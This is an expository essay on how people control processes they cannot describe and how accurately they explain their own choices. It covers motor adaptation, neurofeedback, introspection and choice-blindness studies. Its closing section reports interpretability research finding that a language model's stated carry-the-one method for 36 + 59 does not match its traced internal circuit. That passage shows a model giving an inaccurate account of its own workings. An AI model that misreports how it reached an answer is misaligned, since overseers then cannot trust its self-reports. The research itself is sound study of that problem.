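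Simon also warned that complex systems without such parts might largely escape our understanding, because working out their behavior would take more memory and calculation than we have. He left open how much of the hierarchy we see in the world comes from our failure to notice systems that are not hierarchical. Researchers who look for modules inside a network face the same difficulty, because they may manage to describe only the parts that happen to be separate.

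## Experiments on people controlling what they cannot describe

Experimenters can only find out indirectly which parts of a brain control which others. They can give someone a goal in words while an opaque subsystem works towards a different one. They can also reward a change in brain activity that the person cannot describe. People can control much that they cannot describe, but it is often unclear how much of that control comes from the conscious, verbal layer.

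### An instruction that works and then fails

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, had 18 people turn their wrist to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets spaced 45 degrees apart in a ring. Partway through, the software began rotating the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise, so anyone who pointed at one target hit the next one anticlockwise.

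After two large misses, the experimenters told one group exactly what the software was doing and how to counter it by aiming at the neighbouring target on the clockwise side. Errors immediately fell to nearly zero. But as people kept following the instruction, they began to miss again, and the cursor drifted further and further towards the neighbouring target.

A little arithmetic shows why. Measure angles clockwise from the proper target. Let $a$ be the direction in which the person aims, and $x$ the correction that the motor system has built up without the person's knowledge. The cursor then lands at

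$$a + x - 45$$

The person wants this number to be zero. Mazzoni and Krakauer think the motor system responds to a different error, the gap between where the cursor went and where the person aimed:

$$(a + x - 45) - a = x - 45$$

At first, $a$ is 45 and $x$ is 0. The cursor hits the target but lands 45 degrees from the aim, so the motor system starts to correct. This gap between aim and cursor is largest when the cursor is on target, and it shrinks as the cursor drifts away. If the motor system removed 2% of the remaining gap with each movement (an invented rate), $x$ would be about 17 after 24 movements, and the cursor would land 17 degrees off target.

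To check that people had adapted, the experimenters told them to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target with the rotation still on. They missed by 19 degrees on average, rather than the 45 expected without adaptation, so they had adapted by about 26 degrees without trying to. When the experimenters then switched the rotation off and told them so, people kept missing in the opposite direction for a long time. A lingering habit of aiming to one side did not cause these errors, because when the same people aimed at the neighbouring target with no rotation in another test, they could stop within a single movement.

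A second group adapted to the rotation without any strategy. Over the first 24 movements, the two groups adapted at similar rates (30.4% and 34.9%, not a statistically significant difference). The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that the rates were equal, and the group without a strategy learned more in the end. In interviews, everyone who had used the strategy said they were frustrated at getting worse. None of them knew that the cursor had been getting closer to where they were aiming.

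This is the clearest case of a verbal layer steering a subsystem that follows its own error signal. One sentence from an experimenter redirected the hand on the next movement, so the verbal layer had some control. But it can only give the arm an aim and cannot tell it to stop correcting. Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the correction by a forward model, which predicts where the cursor will go after a given motor command. If they are right, the brain contains a model of the arm's behaviour that people cannot put into words, a possibility that Minsky's example of the walker left open.

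### Subtracting the stated aim

Mazzoni and Krakauer could measure the hidden correction only by stopping the strategy. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, estimated it on every movement. Half of their 60 participants saw 63 numbered landmarks around the target, 5.625 degrees apart, and before each reach they said which number they planned to aim at. Nobody told them about the rotation, which was again 45 degrees and lasted 320 movements. A monitor hid the hand from view.

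The method assumes that the hand's direction is the sum of the stated aim and the implicit correction, so subtracting the aim from the hand's direction gives the correction. If a woman says "three" and her hand goes 43 degrees clockwise, her aim accounts for 16.9 degrees, and the other 26.1 are adaptation she has not reported.

The stated aims varied widely at first, as people explored, and later changed by smaller amounts. The remainder after the subtraction grew slowly and much more smoothly. By the end it was 26.2 degrees for people who saw the cursor only after the reach, and 33.9 degrees for those who saw it throughout. The rest of the compensation came from deliberate aiming.

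People can correct the drift if they have time. In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) also gave people a strategy but trained them for longer. After about 100 movements the drift reversed, and the cursor eventually hit the target again. They concluded that implicit learning has considerable autonomy, and that a strategy provides flexibility when that learning goes wrong. To correct the drift, a person only has to see that the cursor is landing too far clockwise and aim a little less far that way. She doesn't need to know that her motor system is adapting, just as the feedback controller in the earlier example worked without information about its gain.

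### What later work has revised

Taylor and colleagues also measured implicit learning by removing the cursor, telling people to aim straight at the target, and recording the error that remained. The two measures should have agreed, but the subtraction gave a figure about 4.9 degrees higher. The researchers attributed most of this difference to forgetting, partly during a 40-second break for instructions. The difference was no longer reliable when they compared only the last movement before the break with the first one after it. A more serious problem is that the two measures correlated at only 0.36 across people, so one accounted for about 13% of the variation in the other.

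‘t Hart, Taqvi and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Implicit and Explicit Adaptation Do Not Linearly Add*, tested the assumption behind the subtraction in several ways and found that it does not hold. They advise researchers to measure both kinds of adaptation directly. The figures of 26.2 and 33.9 degrees are therefore rough estimates at best. The drift that Mazzoni and Krakauer found does not depend on any subtraction, so this criticism does not apply to it.

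Implicit learning also seems to depend on whether the cursor hits the target, although the original account held that only the gap between aim and cursor matters. In *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning*, Kim, Parvin and Ivry (2019) rotated the cursor by a fixed amount, whatever the person did, and changed only the size of the target. Implicit learning was markedly weaker when the target was big enough for the cursor to hit it. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that errors in the task engage both implicit learning and deliberate strategy, so the two compete. If so, the motor system's learning is less isolated from the person's goal than it looked in 2006, because it depends partly on whether she is reaching that goal.

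Findings also differ on how fast implicit learning is. Taylor and colleagues found it slow, but in *Implicit motor learning within three trials*, Ruttle, ’t Hart and Henriques (2021) measured it after every movement and found it close to its limit after one to three movements. More practice does not seem to remove the limit. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) trained people for five days in a row, and implicit learning still levelled off.

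Whether the strategy backfires depends on details that the person giving the instruction could easily overlook. According to Taylor and colleagues, people without a landmark to aim at can still use the strategy, but they show less implicit learning. The landmark seems to help people follow the instruction, and also to increase the implicit learning that undermines it.

### Rewarding a single neuron

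People have used aims as signals to their arms since infancy. It is harder to see how they could control a part of the brain for which they have no such signal. Fetz (1969), in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity*, recorded from single neurons in the motor region of monkeys' brains and gave the animals a food pellet when a neuron fired at a high rate. Usually a sound or a light also tracked the rate. In one setup, described in Fetz's University of Washington lecture slides, the neuron's firing moved the needle of a meter. After several training sessions, monkeys could raise the activity of a newly found neuron by 50 to 500%.

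Monkeys can learn to make a neuron fire without tensing the muscles that tend to be active with it. In *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, Fetz and Finocchio (1971) put a monkey's arm in a cast and recorded a neuron and four arm muscles. They rewarded bursts from the neuron, sometimes only if the muscles stayed quiet. The neuron could fire without the muscles, which is evidence against the explanation that the monkeys had merely learned to tense a muscle the neuron helps control. *Recruitment and Differential Firing Patterns of Single Units During Conditioning* reviews this work and reports that other monkeys learned to make one neuron fire more while another, recorded through the same electrode, fired less, which is too specific for general excitement to explain.

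The same review lists successes with neurons in rabbits, cats and rats. Experimenters have also trained both rats and people to change the H-reflex, which runs through the spinal cord. Since rats have no verbal theory of the spinal cord, this kind of learning does not require one. People who learn to change the reflex may do so without using their ability to talk about the task.

Experimenters can also give people verbal instructions, as Cerf and colleagues did in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010) with patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Some of the patients' temporal lobe neurons responded to particular people or things, such as Marilyn Monroe. According to the review *Selective visual attention to drive cognitive brain–machine interfaces*, 12 patients looked at two overlaid images, each half visible. A computer changed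 the mixture based on the activity of four neurons, and the patient's task was to make one image completely visible.

The experimenters told the patients to think of the image they wanted, and UCLA Health's *Mind over matter* reports an overall success rate of 70%. Scientific American's *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control* reports that some patients said afterwards that they had tried to strengthen the target, while others said they had tried to fade the distracting picture, and both approaches worked. But when the screen did not respond to their neurons, the success rate fell below a third, so knowing what to think about was not enough.

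For these patients, the explanation "I thought about Marilyn Monroe" is correct and leaves out only the neurons. The experimenters made the task easier by picking neurons that respond to something a person can deliberately think about. The review also points out that, with only four neurons, success meant little more than the target's neuron firing more or the others firing less. So the experiment is good evidence that the accessible layer can steer individual neurons with a familiar signal, but it does not show how people would find an unfamiliar one.

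### A disc whose size nobody explains

Decoded neurofeedback takes away the hint about what to think. Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, first scanned ten people while they looked at striped patches tilted at 10, 70 or 130 degrees. They used the scans to train a decoder, a classifier that estimates the tilt from the pattern of activity in two early visual areas of the brain. A decoder of this type computes a weighted sum of the activity for each tilt, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and turns the sums into probabilities. The probability of the first tilt is

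$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3}}$$

If the three sums are equal, $p_1$ is a third. If $s_1$ is 1 and the others are 0, it rises to about 0.58.

The researchers then randomly chose one tilt as each person's target and stopped showing the patches. On each trial they asked people to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain" to make a green disc as large as possible. The disc appeared six seconds later, and its size depended on the probability of the target tilt. People knew that larger discs earned them more money, but nobody had told them what the size meant.

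In the first 30 trials, the probability of the target was about a third, the level expected by chance. It rose above chance on the first day and, on average, remained so over five or ten days of training. In a test afterwards, people had become better at recognising their target tilt in a noisy image, but not the other two tilts. People who had produced more of the target pattern, summed over all trials, tended to improve more ($r = 0.87$).

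None of them came close to explaining the disc correctly. The researchers then told them that its size had reflected one of the three tilts and asked which one. Their choices were no better than chance, and the published statistic ($\chi^2 = 0.20$) fits a split of four, three and three, so three or four of the ten must have picked correctly. This is a weak test of awareness, because even if each person had a 50% chance of picking the right tilt, four or fewer of the ten would be right 38% of the time.

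*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016) reports more about what people thought they were doing. The disc grew when their brain activity matched a pattern associated with high confidence in a decision or, in other sessions, low confidence. When asked how they had made the disc larger, one participant said "I was counting", another said they had focused on the disc, and a third said they had thought about food. Months later, the researchers asked nine of the participants which group they thought they had been in, and their answers were no better than chance.

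A person who says "I was counting" may be describing her strategy accurately but be wrong to assume that counting made the disc grow. In this respect, these reports differ from false accounts of why someone made a choice.

### Effect sizes, controls and replication

Shibata and colleagues found a large improvement. Their t-value of 5.76 for ten people means that the average improvement was 1.8 times the standard deviation of the change across participants. But the improvement was significant at only one of four noise levels, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

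Six people in a separate control group took both vision tests with no neurofeedback in between. They did not improve significantly, but they also spent no days in the scanner trying to earn money. The comparison within each participant is a better control, because practice, motivation and time in the scanner should have helped with all three tilts, yet only the randomly chosen one improved. A sham condition, with discs based on somebody else's brain activity, would help to show whether the improvement depends on feedback from people's own brain activity.

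Koizumi, Amano and colleagues applied the method to fear in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity* (2016). Therapists can weaken a learned fear by repeatedly pairing the frightening thing with something pleasant, but patients find it distressing to face what they fear. Koizumi and colleagues instead rewarded people whenever their brain activity matched the pattern for a stimulus they had learned to fear, without showing them the stimulus. They reported that the fear diminished. However, The Psychologist points out that someone with a fear of dogs would normally have to look at dogs in the scanner before anyone could build the decoder. The researchers suggest that using brain activity from other people, or images shown too briefly to notice, might avoid this problem. ATR, the institute in Japan where several of them worked, says that clinical use should wait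 for more basic research.

Kazuhisa Shibata and Mitsuo Kawato co-wrote both studies, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. They also helped write *Toward a comprehensive understanding of the neural mechanisms of decoded neurofeedback* (2018), a review of how the method might work. They and others have since published their scans in *The DecNef collection* (2021), so outsiders can check the analyses for statistical mistakes. Testing whether the effect is as large as the first ten participants suggested requires new participants in other laboratories.

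How the score is displayed also matters. In *The Impact of Visual Feedback Design on Self-Regulation Performance and Learning* (2026), people regulated activity in the part of the brain that controls the hand. They could do this with a thermometer that tracked the signal, with a face whose expression changed, or with no feedback, but they clearly improved during the session only with the thermometer. People may therefore fail at neurofeedback because the score gives them too little information, even if they can control the activity.

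### Which part of the person learns?

A simple process can learn from a score alone. Suppose the score is twice the activity of area A minus the activity of area B, and both start at zero. The process raises or lowers each by one unit at random and keeps the change if the score goes up. If it first raises both, the score rises to 1, so it keeps the change. If it then lowers A and raises B, the score falls to −2, so it undoes the change. If it next raises A and lowers B, the score rises to 4, so it keeps the change. By repeating these steps, it can keep increasing the score without any representation of the formula.

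A person could follow this procedure consciously by trying out thoughts and keeping those that are followed by a large disc. But the brain can also learn from reward without conscious thought, and such learning might adjust activity in the visual areas while the person thinks about something unrelated. *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning* (2017) models these two possibilities separately in a simulated visual cortex, using cognitive experiments for the first and automatic experiments for the second. The automatic experiments use the same three tilts as Shibata and colleagues. A simulation can show that each kind of learning would work, but not which kind took place in the scanner.

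The experiments with discs do not settle this either, because both possibilities predict that people will learn to enlarge the disc and may be wrong about how they do it. One test would be to ask people to change their strategy halfway through. If the disc shrinks as soon as someone stops counting, counting probably helped keep it large. If it stays large whatever she thinks about, some other learner is more likely to be responsible. Another test would be to give her strategy to new participants and see whether it works for them. Researchers who give language models a score in the same way face a similar question about what inside the model is learning.

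Even if another learner produces the result in these experiments, the accessible layer understands the instructions, decides to take part and can give up at any time. It steers only as a taxi passenger does, by naming a destination. The rotated cursor provides better evidence of steering, because people say where they will aim before they move, the hand follows, and a new instruction changes the result on the next movement. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* describes such strategies as conscious intentions that people form by reasoning about the task. We can distinguish them from implicit learning because the two sometimes have opposite effects on the movement. With the disc, both would tend to make it larger, so we cannot tell from its size which of them succeeded.

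## Experiments on people explaining their own choices

A person who says "I was counting" when asked how she enlarged a disc is explaining something she has only just learned to do. People more often explain familiar things, such as why they took a job or bought a coat, usually without hesitation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that many of these explanations are inferences. In their view, people work out what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice instead of remembering how they made it, and the result feels to them like an observation. Minsky made much the same point when he called insight into ourselves "figuring-out", but Nisbett and Wilson had experiments to support it.

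### Four identical pairs of stockings

In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson pretended to run a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

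Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, doubt that this shows a lack of awareness. Suppose a woman looks at the stockings from left to right and prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the best so far. She will end up with the last pair. She compares the pairs on quality, and position affects her choice only by determining the order in which she looks at them. So when she denies that position influenced her, she may be describing her decision correctly. Newell and Shanks think a fair test of awareness must ask about information that people used.

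This is a good objection, but it doesn't make all her answers true. If she says she chose the last pair for its finer knit, she is wrong, because all the pairs had the same knit. She also doesn't know that she would have chosen another pair if they had been arranged in a different order.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this doubled the frequency of the related answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These reasons may have been true, because if the rate rose from 10% to 20%, about half of those who gave the related answer would have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often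 have been right that another cause was more important.

### The outsider test

A study by Nisbett and Bellows, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was going to meet the reader. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each of these five details had affected each rating. The experimenters found the true average effects by comparing ratings of the different versions of the file. Outsiders who had not seen the file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

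| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups knew that people take good academic credentials as a sign of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that, to show awareness, a report should be not only correct but also more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. When the woman with the cup says she reached because she was thirsty, she is probably right, but her friend would have said the same, so her explanation is no evidence of inner access. Researchers now also apply this outsider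 test to language models.

The test is less informative when participants do no better than observers. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the similarity between the two groups is a confounded measure of access. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways, as when one looks at a clock and the other hears a church bell. Such a result therefore gives no evidence that the participants had access, but it doesn't show that they lacked it. The study's results for liking are more suggestive than those for intelligence, because for liking the two groups agreed closely on answers that were wrong.

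The low correlations with the true effects are also imprecise. Each is based on only five details, so it would have to exceed about 0.88 to be distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. The correlations also compare group averages, so a reader who said the spilled coffee made no difference to her may have been right, even if it did affect the average rating.

### What people can report reliably

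*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) replaced the general question of whether people can introspect with a more specific one about what they were attending to. Ericsson and Simon proposed that people can report what is in their short-term memory, which briefly holds the information they attend to. People can also report some of what they attended to earlier, if they can still recall it. But if an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer.

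Some processes leave only their final result in short-term memory. We recognise a friend's face without attending to the features that identify it, and we recall a familiar name or move a hand in much the same way. Practice has a similar effect on tasks that once needed attention. Ericsson and Simon compare it to compiling a computer program, which makes the program faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to report. A novice may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert can't.

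Their account suggests that experimenters can get reliable reports by asking people during the task or immediately afterwards, and by asking what they remember thinking rather than how they generally do such tasks. Under good conditions, reports can match behaviour almost perfectly. In an experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were using to sort a card and then placed it. In all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they followed the rule they had stated.

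Asking how a coffee spill affected your liking for someone does not meet these conditions, even if the experimenter asks immediately. You can attend to the spill and to your liking, but the spill's effect is the difference between how much you like them and how much you would have liked them without it. You never experience the second, so you have to estimate it.

The two sides also disagreed about an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords moving. They typically responded within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that those who didn't report the hint said the solution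 had come in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step reported it. They would expect this if the hint sometimes led straight to the answer and left no separate memory.

However, Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. Nisbett and Wilson stress that all of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped. Ericsson and Simon can explain this too, as an inference that filled a gap in memory. Both sides therefore accept that people infer their reasons when they have no relevant memory, but they disagree about how often this happens.

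### The shovel and the chicken shed

Split-brain patients provide an example of such an inference. Surgeons have treated some severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Each half receives visual information mainly from the opposite side of the visual field and controls mainly the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech.

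In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, so that the left half of his brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His explanation of the shovel was a confabulation, a sincere but false account of his reasons. Gazzaniga later called the process in the left half of the brain that produces such explanations the "interpreter".

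The talking half of P.S.'s brain had information about the claw and both choices but not about the snow. A stranger with the same information might well have given the same answer.

The case of P.S. shows that a brain can produce a fluent explanation without information about the real cause, but not how often this happens in healthy people, whose two brain halves can exchange information freely. Even in split-brain patients, the separation may be less complete than older accounts suggest. In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report objects anywhere in the visual field, in words or with either hand, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. Researchers disagree about whether the information travels through remaining connections or one half picks up cues from what the other makes the body do. Either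 way, experimenters can't assume that cutting the corpus callosum keeps information about a picture from the talking half. They have to check that each patient can't name the picture.

### Explaining the wrong face

Experimenters can also lead healthy people to give false explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he handed over the rejected photograph instead, using a conjuring trick with a second card hidden behind each photograph.

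People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including switches they later said they had noticed, they caught no more than 26%. They noticed more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two women looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. The lead researcher told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

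Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say had become very famous without leading to a research programme. The method's advantage is that it can expose an error in one person's answer. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, a reason that can only have come from the photograph in his hand. Other people gave reasons that fitted only the woman they had originally chosen, such as her smile, when the photograph in front of them showed a solemn face. They therefore had some memory of their choice even though they had missed the switch.

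Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. This resemblance doesn't show that most ordinary explanations are invented, though Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading on which even those are suspect. The experiment is also compatible with people having good access to their reasons when they choose, then misremembering what they chose. A woman might know exactly why she preferred one face, forget a few seconds later which face it was, and then describe what she likes about the one in her hand.

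### People who knew how they chose

A more recent study found that people can know a good deal about how they choose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes. Each home had nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts.

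The researchers then worked out the weights from the choices themselves. If someone weighs every attribute in full, the value of a home is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the home's score on an attribute and $w_i$ is that attribute's weight. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Their values are 0.395 and 0.405, so she should narrowly prefer B. But if she takes a shortcut and considers only which home is better on each attribute, A gets 0.75 for being larger and B gets 0.2 for its kitchen, so she should choose A. With enough choices like this, a computer model can estimate both her weights and her method.

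The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 for choices between homes, 0.86 in a repeat study with different sets of homes, and 0.57 for choices between real films. Some people had used only one attribute, which made their reports easy to get right. Excluding these people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

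Morris and colleagues also applied the outsider test. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observers for accurately inferring the weights and method. The participants' own reports were still more accurate, although they had not been paid for accuracy. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is better evidence of access than a high correlation alone, because these observers had much more information than Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders.

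The participants' advantage may not have come from introspection. A woman may know from experience that she hates small homes and infer her weights from that. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they do not rule it out. The conditions were also favourable, because the attributes were listed in a table and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they chose. In a shop or on a date, people may not notice what is influencing them.

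A student thesis by Farber (2026) reached a more pessimistic result. In the study, 471 people chose between foods that varied on nine attributes and then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. However, each person made only 27 choices. In simulations, Morris and colleagues needed a large number of choices to estimate a person's weights accurately, so errors in the estimates may explain some of the mismatches in the thesis.

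### Products, attended steps and processes

These experiments suggest that people can often report the products of their thinking and the steps they attended to, but mostly not the processes that produce them. Someone who decides to look for a large home can later report that aim, but not how her brain turned a floor plan into an impression of spaciousness. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this by distinguishing content from process. They accepted that people have direct access to what they are attending to, to their current sensations and to some intermediate results, and that they usually know their own emotions and plans better than observers do.

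The distinction between products and processes would be true by definition if researchers called anything people can report a product and anything they can't a process. Ericsson and Simon complained that Nisbett and Wilson had left it undefined. Their own appeal to attention is more testable, but only if researchers have evidence of what people attended to besides the reports they want to explain, such as eye-tracking data or what people say when asked to think aloud during the task.

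People easily mistake one step of a mental process for an explanation of the whole process. Nisbett and Wilson asked an acquaintance how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname. This mistake contributes to what Emily Pronin called the introspection illusion, in which people mistake inferences about their own minds for direct observation and trust them too much. Morris and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more introspective did not describe their choices more accurately.

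### Do false explanations impair control?

A false explanation usually comes too late to harm the act it explains. P.S. gave a wrong explanation for choosing the shovel, but he had already correctly matched it to the snow with his left hand. Likewise, the people who countered a rotated cursor could correct their aim without knowing that their motor system was adapting.

False explanations can do more harm when people use them to decide what to change. Insomniacs interviewed after an earlier experiment tended to blame stress or chronic anxiety and overlook smaller causes, such as an overheated room or smoking just before bed. Someone who makes this mistake might give up a stressful job and still sleep badly because the room is too hot. Nisbett and Wilson also argue that some influences affect people only because people are unaware of them. In experiments by Latané and Darley, people were less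 likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but they persistently denied that the others had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson say they would have tried to resist the influence if they had known about it. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test whether knowing would have been enough to overcome the influence.

Other evidence shows more directly that false beliefs about our own choices affect what we do later. In another study with switched pictures, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action, and that this changed their later preferences. But these people were wrong about what they had chosen or done, not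 about why. To test whether false reasons impair control, researchers would have to give some people accurate explanations of their choices and others false ones, and compare how well each group changed how it chose.

Choice blindness reveals a more basic threat to control. A person can control her behavior without knowing her reasons as long as she notices when she gets the wrong result, but most people who received the wrong photograph did not notice. They had little reason to check, though, because nothing depended on which photograph they held.

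## Comparing a language model's explanations with its traced mechanisms

Psychologists checking someone's explanation of a choice have to infer the real causes from behaviour. Researchers studying a language model can also examine the computation behind its answer and compare the steps they find with those in the model's explanation.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

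The researchers also traced the circuit, the internal steps that led the model to answer 95 for 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths and no step that carries a 1. One path works with rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, because the model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

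The model's explanation is partly right, because the circuit does look up 6 + 9, but the part about the tens is false.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations in its training text, most of which describe the method children learn at school. It had no examples of how to add internally, and developed the two paths as training adjusted its weights to make the right next token more likely. Ordinary training does not reward a match between the model's explanation and the method it uses, though researchers have since trained some models specifically to describe their own workings.

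The explanation also fails the outsider test. Any model that had read the same schoolbooks could have written it without access to Haiku's circuit.

### How far to trust the tracing

A single neuron in a language model usually does many unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, and trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. The transcoder has 30 million artificial neurons, or features, of which only a few are active at once. Many features represent something a person can name. To label the arithmetic ones, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" should respond to 200 of them.

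For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They removed the weak contributions and grouped related features by hand. The resulting graph shows the steps in the imitation. It is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by intervening on the original. For example, the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" included a step for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

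The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model is about to write the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature adds last digits, although the test used a citation rather than the sum that the model had explained.

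The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the model drew on some tokens and not others. Researchers from several organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research.

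*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* raises a more specific worry. In a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, a cross-layer transcoder could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but hid the steps the model actually took. Training that keeps few features active can encourage this. Carrying is a chain, since the ones digits determine the carry and the carry changes the tens digit, while the traced circuit has parallel paths. So this kind of error could in principle have hidden a carry. The evidence that it happens in real language models is still preliminary.

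Studies of other models have also found arithmetic very different from the school method. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* finds that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and proposes that they add by manipulating it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circles. A circle with ten positions is a natural way to add last digits, because moving nine places on from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 15. These findings make Haiku's circuit more plausible, though they don't confirm it.

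So Haiku probably did not carry a 1. But this is only one sum, and we need to test many explanations to learn how often models misdescribe their own workings.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku explained its sum only after answering. A chain of thought can help produce the answer, so it is more likely to be faithful. Lindsey and colleagues traced a faithful one in which Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64.

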